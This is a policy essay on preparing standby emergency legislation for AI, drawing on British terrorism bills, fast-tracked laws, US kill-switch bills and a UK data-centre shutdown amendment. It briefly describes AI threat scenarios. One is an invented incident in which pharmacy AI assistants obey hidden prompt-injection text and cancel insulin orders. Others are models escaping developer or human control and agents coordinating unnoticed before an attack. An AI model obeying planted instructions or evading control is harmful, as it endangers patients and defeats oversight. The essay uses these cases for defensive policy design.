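The government published its formal reply, *The Government Response to the Report from the Joint Committee* (2011), in November. James Brokenshire, a Home Office minister, had already explained its position to MPs, as Hansard's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2011) records. He argued that a general order-making power would weaken the 14-day limit and might make 28 days the normal maximum again. He thought that Parliament could discuss sensitive matters with care, and that its recall after that summer's riots showed how quickly it could meet. He also expected the committee's work on the drafts to help Parliament if it ever had to pass them.

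Theresa May, then home secretary, had told the committee she might need the bill in three situations. The police and prosecutors might expect several complex investigations at once, one investigation might look too large for 14 days even before any arrests, or the need might become clear only after arrests. Brokenshire's answer is convincing for the first two, because Parliament could debate the general danger without naming a suspect. It doesn't solve the third, which had worried the committee most. He conceded that no contingency arrangement would be perfect.

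The government did accept one part of the criticism. Section 58 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* lets the home secretary raise the limit to 28 days by order, but only while Parliament is dissolved or before the first Queen's Speech of a new one, and only if the matter is urgent. The official notes to the Act credit the committee's report for this power.

The detailed rules are now in the Terrorism Act, under the heading *Emergency power when parliament dissolved etc. for temporary extension of maximum period* (2000). An order lasts three months. The police can hold someone beyond 14 days only if the chief prosecutor consents and a senior judge agrees. The independent reviewer of terrorism legislation must examine any application to do so. When Parliament returns, the minister must present the order, which lapses after 20 days unless both Houses approve it. At all other times the government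 would still have to introduce a bill.

In February 2012 Armstrong tried to extend the order-making power to cases where concerns about time, safety or a fair trial made a bill impracticable. He withdrew his amendment "with apprehension" after the government refused to accept it.

The drafts had been public for 17 months when section 58 took effect in July 2012. In that time the committee had found that nobody could pass the bills during an election. If officials had kept the drafts secret, they might not have noticed this defect until the police were holding suspects and Parliament had dissolved. A British standby bill for AI would have the same defect, and its drafters can easily correct it now.

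Publication could not solve the committee's main problem, however, because the bills were already public and the difficulty was with the evidence for using them. In an AI emergency, that evidence might include an unpatched software flaw or an intelligence report about a foreign laboratory. Ministers could have good reasons to withhold both from a public debate, even if the bill had been public for years.

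### When would the government use the bill?

On 1 September 2011 the Home Office published a second draft of this kind, the Enhanced Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill. Parliament was then considering the ordinary measures, which would let the government restrict the movements and contacts of people it suspected of terrorism but could not prosecute. The draft would have added stricter ones. In a letter sent with the Home Office's *Report on Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill* (2011), the government told Parliament's human rights committee that it did not think the stricter measures were needed and hoped they never would be. It published the draft early so that Parliament could comment and ministers could revise it before any emergency.

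Another joint committee, chaired by the Labour MP Bob Ainsworth, reported on the draft in November 2012. It accepted that such measures might be necessary, but Ainsworth was disappointed that the government was "vague about the types of circumstances" in which it would introduce the bill (UK Parliament, *Report on the Draft Enhanced Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill*, 2012).

According to Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat peer on the committee, the government answered that circumstances were exceptional when a serious terrorist threat required the extra powers. This definition is circular, because it amounts to using the bill when it is needed. Doocey pointed out that somebody had asked for the measures before the 2012 Olympic Games, when there was a large public event but no particular emergency. Her speech is in Hansard's *Draft Enhanced Terrorism Prevention and Investigation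 Measures Bill* (2013).

Publishing the draft is therefore not enough, because readers also need to know roughly when ministers would introduce it. An exhaustive list would be unwise, since the next emergency may not be on it, but a government can give useful examples, as May did with her three situations for the detention bills. For AI, ministers could say that they would introduce the bill if a model was operating on servers its developer did not control and a company had refused to disconnect it. They could add that they would not introduce it just because a model had scored highly on a test.

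Doocey also raised the problem of evidence. One witness had told the committee that a home secretary asking for the bill would almost be saying "trust me, or don't trust me, if you dare". Doocey did not want members to rely on trust or on private briefings for a chosen few. She preferred a suggestion in the government's reply to brief the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who can see secret material, and have it report to Parliament.

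### Keeping only part of it secret

A government could publish the law and put the details it wants to protect in a classified annex. The annex must not create a power or a duty. If the bill required developers to keep a working shutdown control, for example, the annex could describe how inspectors test it. But an annex that decided which developers were covered would be secret law, and a company could break it without knowing. Officials will be tempted to move awkward material from the public text into the annex, so somebody outside the department has to read both.

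A cross-party committee could review the draft in secret. Such a committee is a good way to examine secret evidence, and the House bill on presidential documents sensibly includes the minority party and cleared staff. But committee review is a poor substitute for publishing the legal text. Members can't ask a cloud company whether it could obey an order if the company isn't allowed to see the clause, and they may know too little about AI to notice the problem themselves. They also can't explain their doubts to colleagues. When ministers introduce the bill, everyone else in the chamber will be reading it for the first time, and some may be told that the committee has already approved it.

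Publication after a fixed time works better for advice than for emergency texts. The Presidential Records Act lets an American president restrict access to confidential advice for up to 12 years after leaving office. That gives officials some room to be frank, and historians get the papers eventually. Classified papers can stay closed much longer. The George W. Bush Library lists drafts dated January 1989, including messages to Congress, that archivists were still withholding in September 2017. After 28 years, it was too late for criticism of the drafts to be useful.

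The system also depends on governments keeping their records. In April 2026 the open-government group American Oversight and the American Historical Association sued over a Justice Department memo about the Presidential Records Act. They wanted to stop the Trump administration from disregarding the act and from losing or destroying records. A federal court issued an emergency order in May.

Even a reliable 12-year rule would be far too slow for AI, where a threshold can go out of date within a year. It would be better to end secrecy when the reason for it ends. Armstrong's committee took this approach when it proposed that the home secretary explain an extension once the danger to a trial had passed. A government could also release the evidence about a software flaw as soon as companies had fixed it. A fixed date would still be a useful backstop. For example, officials who wanted to keep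 an annex closed for more than a year could be required to justify this to the committee and give a new date.

### Which parts of an AI bill could stay confidential?

There is no good reason to keep most of an AI emergency bill secret, because it sets out what the government may do to people and what they must do. The case for secrecy is stronger for the related plans and evidence.

| Material | Publish it? | Why |
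|---|---|---|
| Definitions, powers, trigger, appeals, penalties and expiry | Yes | Companies must be able to obey the law, and outsiders can find mistakes in it |
| When ministers would introduce the bill | Yes, with examples | Legislators can object if ministers try to use it for something else |
| Purpose of each clause and who proposed it | Yes | Later drafters and legislators need both |
| Officials' legal and policy advice | After a fixed time | Officials can be frank, and the public can still judge their work later |
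| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The method and pass mark, but not every question | A developer could train its model on the questions, and some might help a criminal |
| How shutdown controls work and where backups are | No | An attacker could disable them |
| How the government detects misuse | No | An operator could learn how to stay unnoticed |
| Emergency contacts | No | An intruder could impersonate or obstruct them |
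| Evidence for a particular order | As much as is safe | The company needs to contest it, and a judge can see the rest |

The trigger is the hardest part to divide between public and secret. The legal test should be public, for example that an AI system poses a serious and immediate danger to life. But officials may also have a private warning sign, such as a pattern of network traffic, that makes them start an investigation. They can keep that sign secret because it gives them no power over anyone. If the bill allowed an order whenever the pattern appeared, the pattern would become part of the law and they would have to publish it.

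Capability tests raise a similar difficulty. The government could publish its testing methods, as Fatima Faisal Khan wants, without releasing every question about biological weapons. Experts from outside the government could review the questions in confidence and publish their opinions of the test, including any disagreements. At least some of them should come from outside the companies whose models are being tested.

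A developer may reasonably want to keep its security arrangements out of a public annex, but it could also label embarrassing test results as confidential. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws without distinguishing between the two. A narrower exemption could protect details that would help an attacker or let a competitor copy a system, while still letting the government disclose that a shutdown control had failed its inspection.

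Whatever stays secret, a company that receives an emergency order needs to know what it must do, which legal test the government thinks has been met, and enough of the facts to respond. Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not explain why its restrictions were necessary. If the explanation had depended on a jailbreak that could help other attackers, he could have given the technical details privately to Anthropic's security staff and a judge, and published only the legal reasons.

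## How can a prepared bill be passed quickly without passing the wrong text?

A standby bill looks finished because it has schedules and explanatory notes, and lawyers may have revised it for years. Legislators may therefore assume that somebody has already checked whether it fits the crisis, which nobody could have done before the crisis began. They know to search for gaps in a bill that officials wrote in two days, because it usually looks rushed.

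Ministers may also resist changing a settled text because every change takes time. In March 1972 the British government wanted to suspend Northern Ireland's parliament before Easter, so it introduced almost identical bills in both Houses at once. This worked only if neither House amended its bill. Sir Joseph Pilling, then an official, had to write notes for the minister explaining why the amendments were bad, but he could not give the real reason, which was that any change would have made the minister miss his deadline. Pilling described this to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's inquiry for *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), a study of bills that British governments had hurried through Parliament.

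### The Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days later. Each House took all the bill's stages in a single day, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation*. The Act let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain.

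Clive Walker, a professor of criminal justice at Leeds, told the committee that the Home Office later admitted drawing up contingency plans during 1973, at least ten months before the Birmingham bombings. It is unclear whether those plans included a complete draft bill or only a list of powers. Walker objected to the secrecy of the preparation rather than the preparation itself, and to ministers revealing the plans only when Parliament was least likely to examine them.

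Walker blamed several of the Act's faults on how the government had produced it. It dealt only with Irish terrorism, for example, and left out electronic surveillance. Brice Dickson, a law professor in Belfast, pointed out that the Act gave the police in Northern Ireland extra arrest powers although they had received a special arrest power the year before. That suggests nobody had carefully compared the text with the law then in force. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against the seven-day detention power.

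The powers were due to lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament kept renewing them in one form or another until the Terrorism Act 2000 made many of them permanent, so the "temporary provisions" lasted about 26 years. Lord Baker, a former home secretary, valued the yearly renewal because it gave Parliament a regular debate on the terrorist threat. Dickson thought the debates were too short and that MPs had little evidence about how the police were using the powers. He added that the official reviewers never asked whether ordinary law would have been enough. Baker acknowledged that Parliament always approved the renewal, which supports Dickson's view that it was a weak safeguard.

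Pilling defended Roy Jenkins, then home secretary, who could hardly have told an angry country that a committee would report in a year. That is a good reason to legislate quickly, but lawyers could have compared an old plan with current law in days at most, and Jenkins could have published the comparison with the bill.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Several of its ideas predated the attacks. In 2000, the Clinton administration had asked Congress to extend the law on tracing telephone calls so that it clearly covered the internet, and a House committee had approved new powers against foreign banks involved in money laundering. Neither proposal had become law, but the Act included versions of both. It also allowed intelligence investigators to use roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect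 from one phone to another. The police had been able to use them in criminal cases since 1986.

Congress had weeks to consider the subject but only about two days to consider the final text. On 3 October the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a compromise bill. House leaders then replaced it with a different text, closer to the Senate's, before the House voted on 12 October. The final version appeared on 23 October, and the House passed it on 24 October and the Senate on 25 October. Members who had followed the committee's work had learned about a different bill from the one they voted on. The same could happen with a published standby bill if ministers changed it shortly before the vote.

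The Act's sunset clause set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two, on roving wiretaps and access to business records, a new expiry date. It then extended those two several times. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress renewed them but banned the bulk collection. They lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on another extension. The sunset clause therefore helped bring about one important reform, but only after most of the original powers had become permanent.

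### Clauses that were waiting for a bill

A fast-moving bill also attracts clauses that have little to do with the emergency. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that officials often have "one or two things from the back pocket" that they would like to add, and that the temptation to try is almost irresistible.

After a bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, in August 1998, the government recalled Parliament and passed a terrorism bill in two days. Prime Minister Tony Blair told MPs he was also using the recall to enact long-held plans on conspiracy to commit crimes abroad. The bill's main provision let a court hear a senior police officer's opinion that a defendant belonged to a banned organization. In February 2009 the chief prosecutor for England and Wales, Keir Starmer, reported that he could find no case in which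 prosecutors there had used this provision. Police in Northern Ireland had never been willing to disclose the intelligence behind such an opinion.

Governments sometimes use clauses in ways that few legislators expected. The UK Parliament passed the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act in 2001 in response to the September 11 attacks. In 2008 the government used the Act's asset-freezing powers against Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank.

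Hurried laws do not always turn out badly. Steven Durno of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, criticized rushed legislation but could name only one fast-tracked law that had proved unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Another witness conceded it was hard to prove how much scrutiny affected a law's quality. The terrorism cases show a narrower problem. Haste lets in powers that the emergency does not require and that later parliaments find hard to remove.

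### What the Lords committee recommended

The committee concluded that nobody could list in advance all the circumstances that justify hurrying a bill. It recommended instead that the responsible minister make an oral statement to the Lords when the bill arrives there, and repeat the details in the bill's explanatory notes. The statement should answer eight questions:

- Why does the bill need fast-tracking?
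- Why does each part of it need fast-tracking?
- What have ministers done to give Parliament as much time as possible?
- How far have outside groups been able to influence the proposal?
- Does the bill have a sunset clause and, if not, why not?
- Are there arrangements to review the law afterwards and, if not, why not?
- Has anyone assessed whether existing law is enough?
- Have the relevant parliamentary committees had a chance to examine the bill?

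The committee also wanted ministers to consult committees and interested groups before second reading in all but the most extreme cases. To show that this was possible, it cited a 2008 bill on anonymous witnesses, on which the government had consulted the Law Society within the six weeks between a court ruling and the new law. It wanted a review to follow, ideally within one year and within two at most. The committee rejected a formal certificate of urgency. Ministers already sign a certificate that each bill respects human rights, and several witnesses thought it worked poorly because ministers did not have to give their reasons.

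The Lords can enforce these recommendations by refusing to suspend the standing order that forbids taking two stages of a bill on one day. The committee promised to recommend a refusal if a minister's answers were inadequate. But Parliament seldom uses such powers. Eric Metcalfe of JUSTICE knew of no occasion in the previous 20 or 30 years when it had refused a government's request to hurry a bill.

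UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010) reports that the government accepted the recommendation to justify fast-tracking in a statement and in the explanatory notes. The Cabinet Office's guide for officials now also requires a justification, according to UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*. Ministers do not always follow the rule. In the April 2025 debate on the steel bill, Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained that the government had left two of the committee's questions unanswered (Parallel Parliament).

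The eight questions mainly test whether ministers need to hurry. They do not cover whether a text written for one emergency suits another, because most hurried bills are written for the event that prompted them. A standby bill needs extra checks that its text fits the emergency at hand.

### A checking procedure for a standby AI bill

A government can prepare the procedure in advance as well as the text. In 1969 the home secretary, James Callaghan, commissioned draft legislation in case the crisis in Northern Ireland worsened. The government's chief drafter supplied the clauses and wrote a handbook on taking a bill through Parliament very quickly. Ministers did not need either until 1973. According to Chilcot, the work on procedure then proved as important as the work on content.

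For an AI bill, the procedure could have six steps:

1. Officials write a two-page statement of what happened. It separates what they know from what they suspect, names anyone who is refusing to act, and lists the existing powers they have tried or ruled out.
2. The bill's owner compares the crisis with the one that the drafters assumed, using the notes kept for each clause. A lawyer who did not work on the bill checks the comparison.
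3. Drafters mark every change since the last published version, including deletions, and record who asked for it and why. They update the list if anyone changes the bill again before the final vote.
4. Ministers remove each power that they cannot connect to a person, company or system involved in this emergency. Appeals and other safeguards stay in.
5. The bill expires after six months.
6. A named committee reviews the law three months after it takes effect, and publishes its findings by a date fixed in the bill.

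Officials could probably finish the first four steps in half a day, while members travelled to Parliament, so the steps would delay the law only if Parliament was already sitting. Without them, members may lack even the basic facts. In 1972, on the same day that a court ruled on the army's powers in Northern Ireland, ministers introduced a bill to reverse the ruling and Parliament passed it. The 30-page judgment was still arriving by telex, and opposition parties offered the government their photocopiers so that members could read it.

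If a bill is passed in a day, a time limit much shorter than six months could cause a second rush, because the normal gaps between stages of a long British bill add up to about ten weeks. With a six-month limit and a review that reports after three months, ministers have another three to pass a properly examined replacement or let the powers end.

In 2004 the Law Lords ruled against the detention powers in Britain's 2001 terrorism Act. The government then pushed a replacement through Parliament in 17 days, partly because the old powers were about to expire. By contrast, in February 2008 Parliament passed an emergency banking law in three days so that the government could nationalize Northern Rock. Parliament had a year to replace that law, and the Lords spent almost three months on the replacement even though it also had a deadline.

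### An incident that the draft did not foresee

In an invented incident, British pharmacies discover at 7 am on a Tuesday that their ordering software cancelled thousands of insulin orders overnight. The software uses AI assistants built on models from four developers. By noon, investigators have traced the cancellations to hidden text in an online medical catalogue, which the assistants had read as an instruction. The catalogue's owner deletes the text, but three wholesalers have already promised the insulin to buyers abroad and will not break those contracts without a legal order. Government lawyers find no existing power that would work in time.

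The government has a standby bill of 30 clauses, written for a model that had escaped its developer's control. It lets a minister order developers and cloud companies to shut a model down, makes developers register their largest models, and lets officials take copies of model weights. If Parliament passed the bill unchanged, the minister could shut down the four models. The pharmacies would then lose the software they need to order more insulin, and the wholesalers could still send the existing stock abroad.

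The comparison in step 2 shows the problem quickly:

| | Assumed in the draft | What happened | Change to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One model has escaped its developer's control | Assistants on four models followed an outsider's hidden instruction | Rewrite the trigger to cover a serious loss of medicine supplies caused through an AI system |
| Who must act | The developer or a cloud company | Three wholesalers | Add a power to make wholesalers hold stock and deliver it to pharmacies, with protection from contract claims |
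| Effect of a shutdown | Stops the harm | Makes ordering harder | Remove the general shutdown power |

At step 4, the technology department argues for keeping the register of models in the bill, because it has waited years for a chance to create one and may not get another. It could be right. John Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests that reformers should use such moments, but the procedure is designed to stop them from doing so in an emergency bill. Ministers could announce an ordinary bill for the register on the same day, while people are still paying attention.

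Whether to keep the shutdown power is a harder choice. Whoever planted the text might try again with another catalogue, and next time the assistants might order the wrong doses. Ministers could reasonably keep a narrow power to suspend automatic medicine orders for 48 hours. In making the comparison, they have to explain which danger the power is for, though they must still decide whether to keep it.

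By Tuesday evening the bill has nine clauses, three of them new, and the government publishes it with the list of changes. The wholesalers' lawyers notice that the protection from contract claims covers only British contracts, although the buyers are abroad. Parliament cannot change another country's law, so ministers add a promise to compensate wholesalers who lose a foreign lawsuit. MPs pass the bill on Wednesday. It expires after six months, and the Commons health committee begins its review in the third month.

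The procedure would not have worked if investigators had blamed the wrong cause. If a short statement identifies which claims are only suspicions, legislators at least know which clauses to reconsider when the facts change.

### The Senate exchange of 16 September 2026

Even a carefully checked bill may not pass Congress quickly. On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. He argued that people must be able to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable, and warned that in the worst case, a model that could improve itself might escape effective human control. The bill would make companies responsible for the shutdown switch, and Kennedy presented it as a balance between innovation and public safety.

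Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought passing an AI bill by the normal route "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections, and probably also in the short session after them. He was unsure whether anyone would object to his request. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, he conceded that his text was imperfect but considered it necessary because he expected lawmakers to do nothing otherwise.

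Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and that was enough to block the request. Anadolu Agency reports that he wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. An open-ended rule might affect search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyzes prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay.

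A drafter could answer Paul's question about prescriptions with a narrower definition. If Kennedy had settled the definition with other senators' offices beforehand, Paul would have had a weaker case. But no drafting could have satisfied his demand for a study first. Both men had a point. Congress had been discussing AI for years, and Kennedy could fairly doubt that another committee would change much, but Paul was being asked to let a national requirement through without the usual chance to amend it.

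There was no immediate emergency that day, and senators might be more willing to agree during one, but public alarm does not guarantee their agreement. In December 2024, after many unexplained drone sightings over New Jersey and New York, Paul blocked a similar request to expand the government's powers to detect and stop drones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul blocks Schumer bill on mystery drone detection*.

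Unanimous consent is also a poor test of a bill's text because it doesn't require anyone to check whether the text fits the crisis. A senator who dislikes one definition may have to block the whole bill to change it, and senators who haven't read the bill can let it pass by staying silent. The British system doesn't require this check either, and a government with a Commons majority can usually hurry a bill through even if many MPs have doubts.

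Sponsors of an American standby bill should therefore plan for an objection. They could send every Senate office the text and the comparison before asking for consent, and have a narrower version ready. They should also line up the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and assume that passage will take days or weeks. Kennedy's pessimism about the ordinary route was justified, at least in the short term. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that separate talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled, with no committee action expected before the election.

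### Could the legislature meet?

All of this assumes that legislators can assemble. Kevin Frazier has examined what American state legislatures could do if an AI emergency disrupted normal government. He argues that researchers have concentrated on governors and neglected legislatures. In many states, governors lost legal authority and public support for sweeping emergency action during the COVID-19 pandemic, while legislatures gained influence. A governor facing an AI attack on the power grid might therefore need the legislature's help more than they would have before the pandemic.

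Thirty-five state constitutions contain a continuity-of-government provision based on a template that the federal government promoted at the height of the Cold War. These provisions give legislatures special powers to keep the government working in a disaster. States have rarely used them, so courts have not settled which events trigger them or how far the powers go. Officials at the time were presumably thinking of nuclear war, and a court might not treat an attack by AI agents on a state's computers as the same kind of event. Frazier wants scholars to work out the meaning now and states to amend any unclear provisions before they need them.

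A legislature that has the power to act may still be unable to meet. The Texas legislature, for example, holds a regular session of at most 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call it back in between. If an incident occurred in an even-numbered year, legislators could pass a standby bill only if the governor called them back.

Remote voting would help members who cannot travel, but an AI incident might disable the networks they need. Someone could also imitate a member's face or voice on a video call. States that allow remote votes should agree on a separate way to confirm each member's identity, such as a code handed over in person. They should also choose a second meeting place and decide how many members must attend if some cannot be reached. A state could test the plan by calling every member without warning and counting how many could reach the capitol within a day.

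## Is it better to hold a bill ready or enact the power now?

A legislature has to meet before it can pass a standby bill. A standing power is already law, so an official can use it while members are still travelling. It can also make companies prepare for an order before one arrives. The drawback is that officials also hold the power outside a crisis, when they could use it against a company they are angry with.

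British politicians argued over this choice in 2026. MPs and peers from several parties wanted ministers to have the power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency, but the government refused.

### How the two compare

| Test | Standby bill | Standing power |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A day at best in Britain, and often much longer in the United States | Hours, once officials know what has happened |
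| Fit to the crisis | Ministers can rewrite it for the incident | The wording is fixed, and an incident outside it needs a new law |
| Democratic consent | Legislators know the emergency but have little time to read the text | Legislators have time to read the text but must guess at the emergency |
| Risk of abuse | No one can use it until it passes, but frightened legislators may pass too much | Officials can use it at any time, so its limits have to restrain them |

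The difference in speed matters only once somebody has noticed the problem. In the invented incident at the water company, an order under a standing power arrived 28 hours before one under a standby bill, which is a long time if an intruder is changing how the works treat drinking water. But neither kind of law would have helped in the days before the July attack on Hugging Face. Over several days beforehand, about 1,200 AI agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files without anyone noticing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

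A standby bill should fit the crisis better than a standing power, provided ministers adapt it. Drafters of standing powers often seek the same flexibility by letting ministers fill in the details later, which weakens the legislature's consent. In March 2026 the government asked the House of Lords for a power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. The minister, Lord Hanson, defended the broad wording on the grounds that AI was changing so fast. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, objected to "one person in one department having absolute power", according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*, but peers approved the power.

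A standby bill carries less risk of abuse than an enacted power, but only until it passes. In a crisis, legislators may accept a power they would have narrowed in a calmer year, and some temporary terrorism powers have lasted for decades.

### What a bill cannot do before it passes

An unpassed bill binds nobody, so a data centre operator can turn away an official who asks to inspect its shutdown controls. The bill also can't make a company separate one customer's agents from another's, arrange a backup for a hospital or practise receiving an order at 3 am. Some of this work would probably take engineers weeks or months, which they won't have if Parliament passes the bill on the second day of a crisis.

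The campaign group ControlAI wants companies and governments to do this work early. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes the switch as a set of procedures more than a physical device, and points out that an engineer who sees a danger in another company's system might need days to reach someone who can stop it. The group suggests shutting down every advanced AI service for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. The shutdowns could harm a hospital that relied on one of the services, and they would test only a complete shutdown. In a real emergency, officials would more often want to stop a few accounts or one group of servers, so companies should practise that.

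Without a statute, a government can ask companies to prepare voluntarily, or make preparation a condition of public contracts. Neither method works on a company that refuses and sells nothing to the state. Legislators could also enact the duty to build and test shutdown controls now, and leave the power to order a shutdown in the standby bill. This would suit people who accept the engineering requirements but don't trust ministers with the power to order a shutdown. In an emergency, though, ministers would still have to wait for Parliament to pass the bill.

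Enacting a law does not produce working controls immediately either. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would allow 90 days to write the rules for those controls, and the bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Alex Sobel's amendment

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to update the security rules for essential services. The bill would extend those rules to medium and large data centres, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted to add "last-resort powers" over the data centres and the AI systems they run. ControlAI worked with him on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

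The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would let ministers make regulations giving the secretary of state power to direct a shutdown. Before using that power, the secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational failure in a network that the bill covers.
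- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused it or contributed to it.
- The failure is reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The regulations would also have to require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey directions, keep a secure channel open to ministers and hold regular exercises. Before restarting after a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat. Failing to meet these duties would be a criminal offence. The secretary of state would have to report each direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

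Eleven other MPs signed the amendment. Seven were Labour, including Dawn Butler and John McDonnell. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman, a former science minister, and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

Sobel's text targets the companies that own the servers, which the American Kill Switch Act may not cover. But its definitions are narrower than its supporters suggest. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the power would help if someone was using British data centres for cyberattacks, or if the government believed a company was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The text requires that a network has already suffered a failure and that the AI system is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A secret model that only its developer uses would meet neither condition.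 Even the water-company incident may not qualify, because only the intruder was using the copies on the rented servers.

Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that data centres could challenge a shutdown in the High Court, but the amendment provides for this only when officials step in because they suspect an operator of breaching its duties to prepare. The court could then cancel the requirements or order compensation. An operator that had prepared properly and then received a shutdown direction could probably seek ordinary judicial review, but the amendment gives it no further right. Oddly for a last-resort power, the text also doesn't expressly make it an offence to disobey the direction itself.

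A committee could have corrected these faults in an afternoon. The amendment also shows that enacting a power now can mean only giving ministers permission to create one. If Parliament had accepted the amendment, the power would not have existed until ministers wrote the regulations, which the amendment did not require them to do.

### Why the government refused

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists Sobel's amendment for debate on 16 June, when the Commons considered the bill, but MPs never voted on it. They voted on only three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Two concerned foreign technology and hostile states. The third, recorded in Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages*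 (2026), was about sharing data with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the Lords in early September. He argued that the government had no clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown and called his amendment a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

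The UK government rejected the call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that the AI Security Institute would keep studying the risks. Officials were still considering more targeted measures.

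The point about other countries is correct, but it doesn't address the case the two amendments were written for, a harmful system on a British server whose owner refuses to disconnect it. A British minister can do little about a dangerous system running in the United States. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a similar point, which gave Hale (2026) the headline *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*. Britain also depends on decisions made in the United States. In the June debate, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded MPs that the US government had just cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5.

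Ministers could have made a better argument from their own bill, which would already let the technology secretary direct regulated organisations to take specific, proportionate steps against a cyber threat to national security. Hunton gives isolating a high-risk network as an example. Because the bill covers data centres, the government could perhaps use this power to have a dangerous AI system disconnected. If so, the amendments would mainly have added clarity and preparation.

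They would also have given Parliament a firmer right to know, because Sobel's seven-day report had no exceptions. A minister told the bill's committee in February that some part of Parliament would be able to examine even redacted directions. In a later letter, he said publication to Parliament would be the default, with exceptions for national security, and a committee member complained that this was not quite the same promise, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

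On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment of its own, meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation and secondary legislation would follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticized the amendment for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection might reveal a danger before an emergency starts, but ministers would then need authority to act on it.

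The bill had reached report stage in the Lords by September, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. On 16 November, a major vote was still eight days away, according to Martin (2026), *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. By then, the technology department that introduced the bill no longer existed, and the culture department had taken the bill over. Sobel's wording would still have worked because it refers only to "the Secretary of State", but a standby bill could easily have lost the official responsible for it.

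At the start of December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. His proposals, in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, also included a new Cabinet committee on AI. Even with such an agreement, ministers would need a legal power to step in at home.

### A power with a 72-hour limit

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has tried to design a standing power that is hard to misuse. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, is mostly about ordinary safety standards and government inspections. The emergency power is for dangers that the standards have missed. Congress would give it only to senior officials in named offices, who would have to take technical advice. They could order a specific fix, recall a model already in use, or halt a model's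 development, internal use or release.

An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case quickly, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

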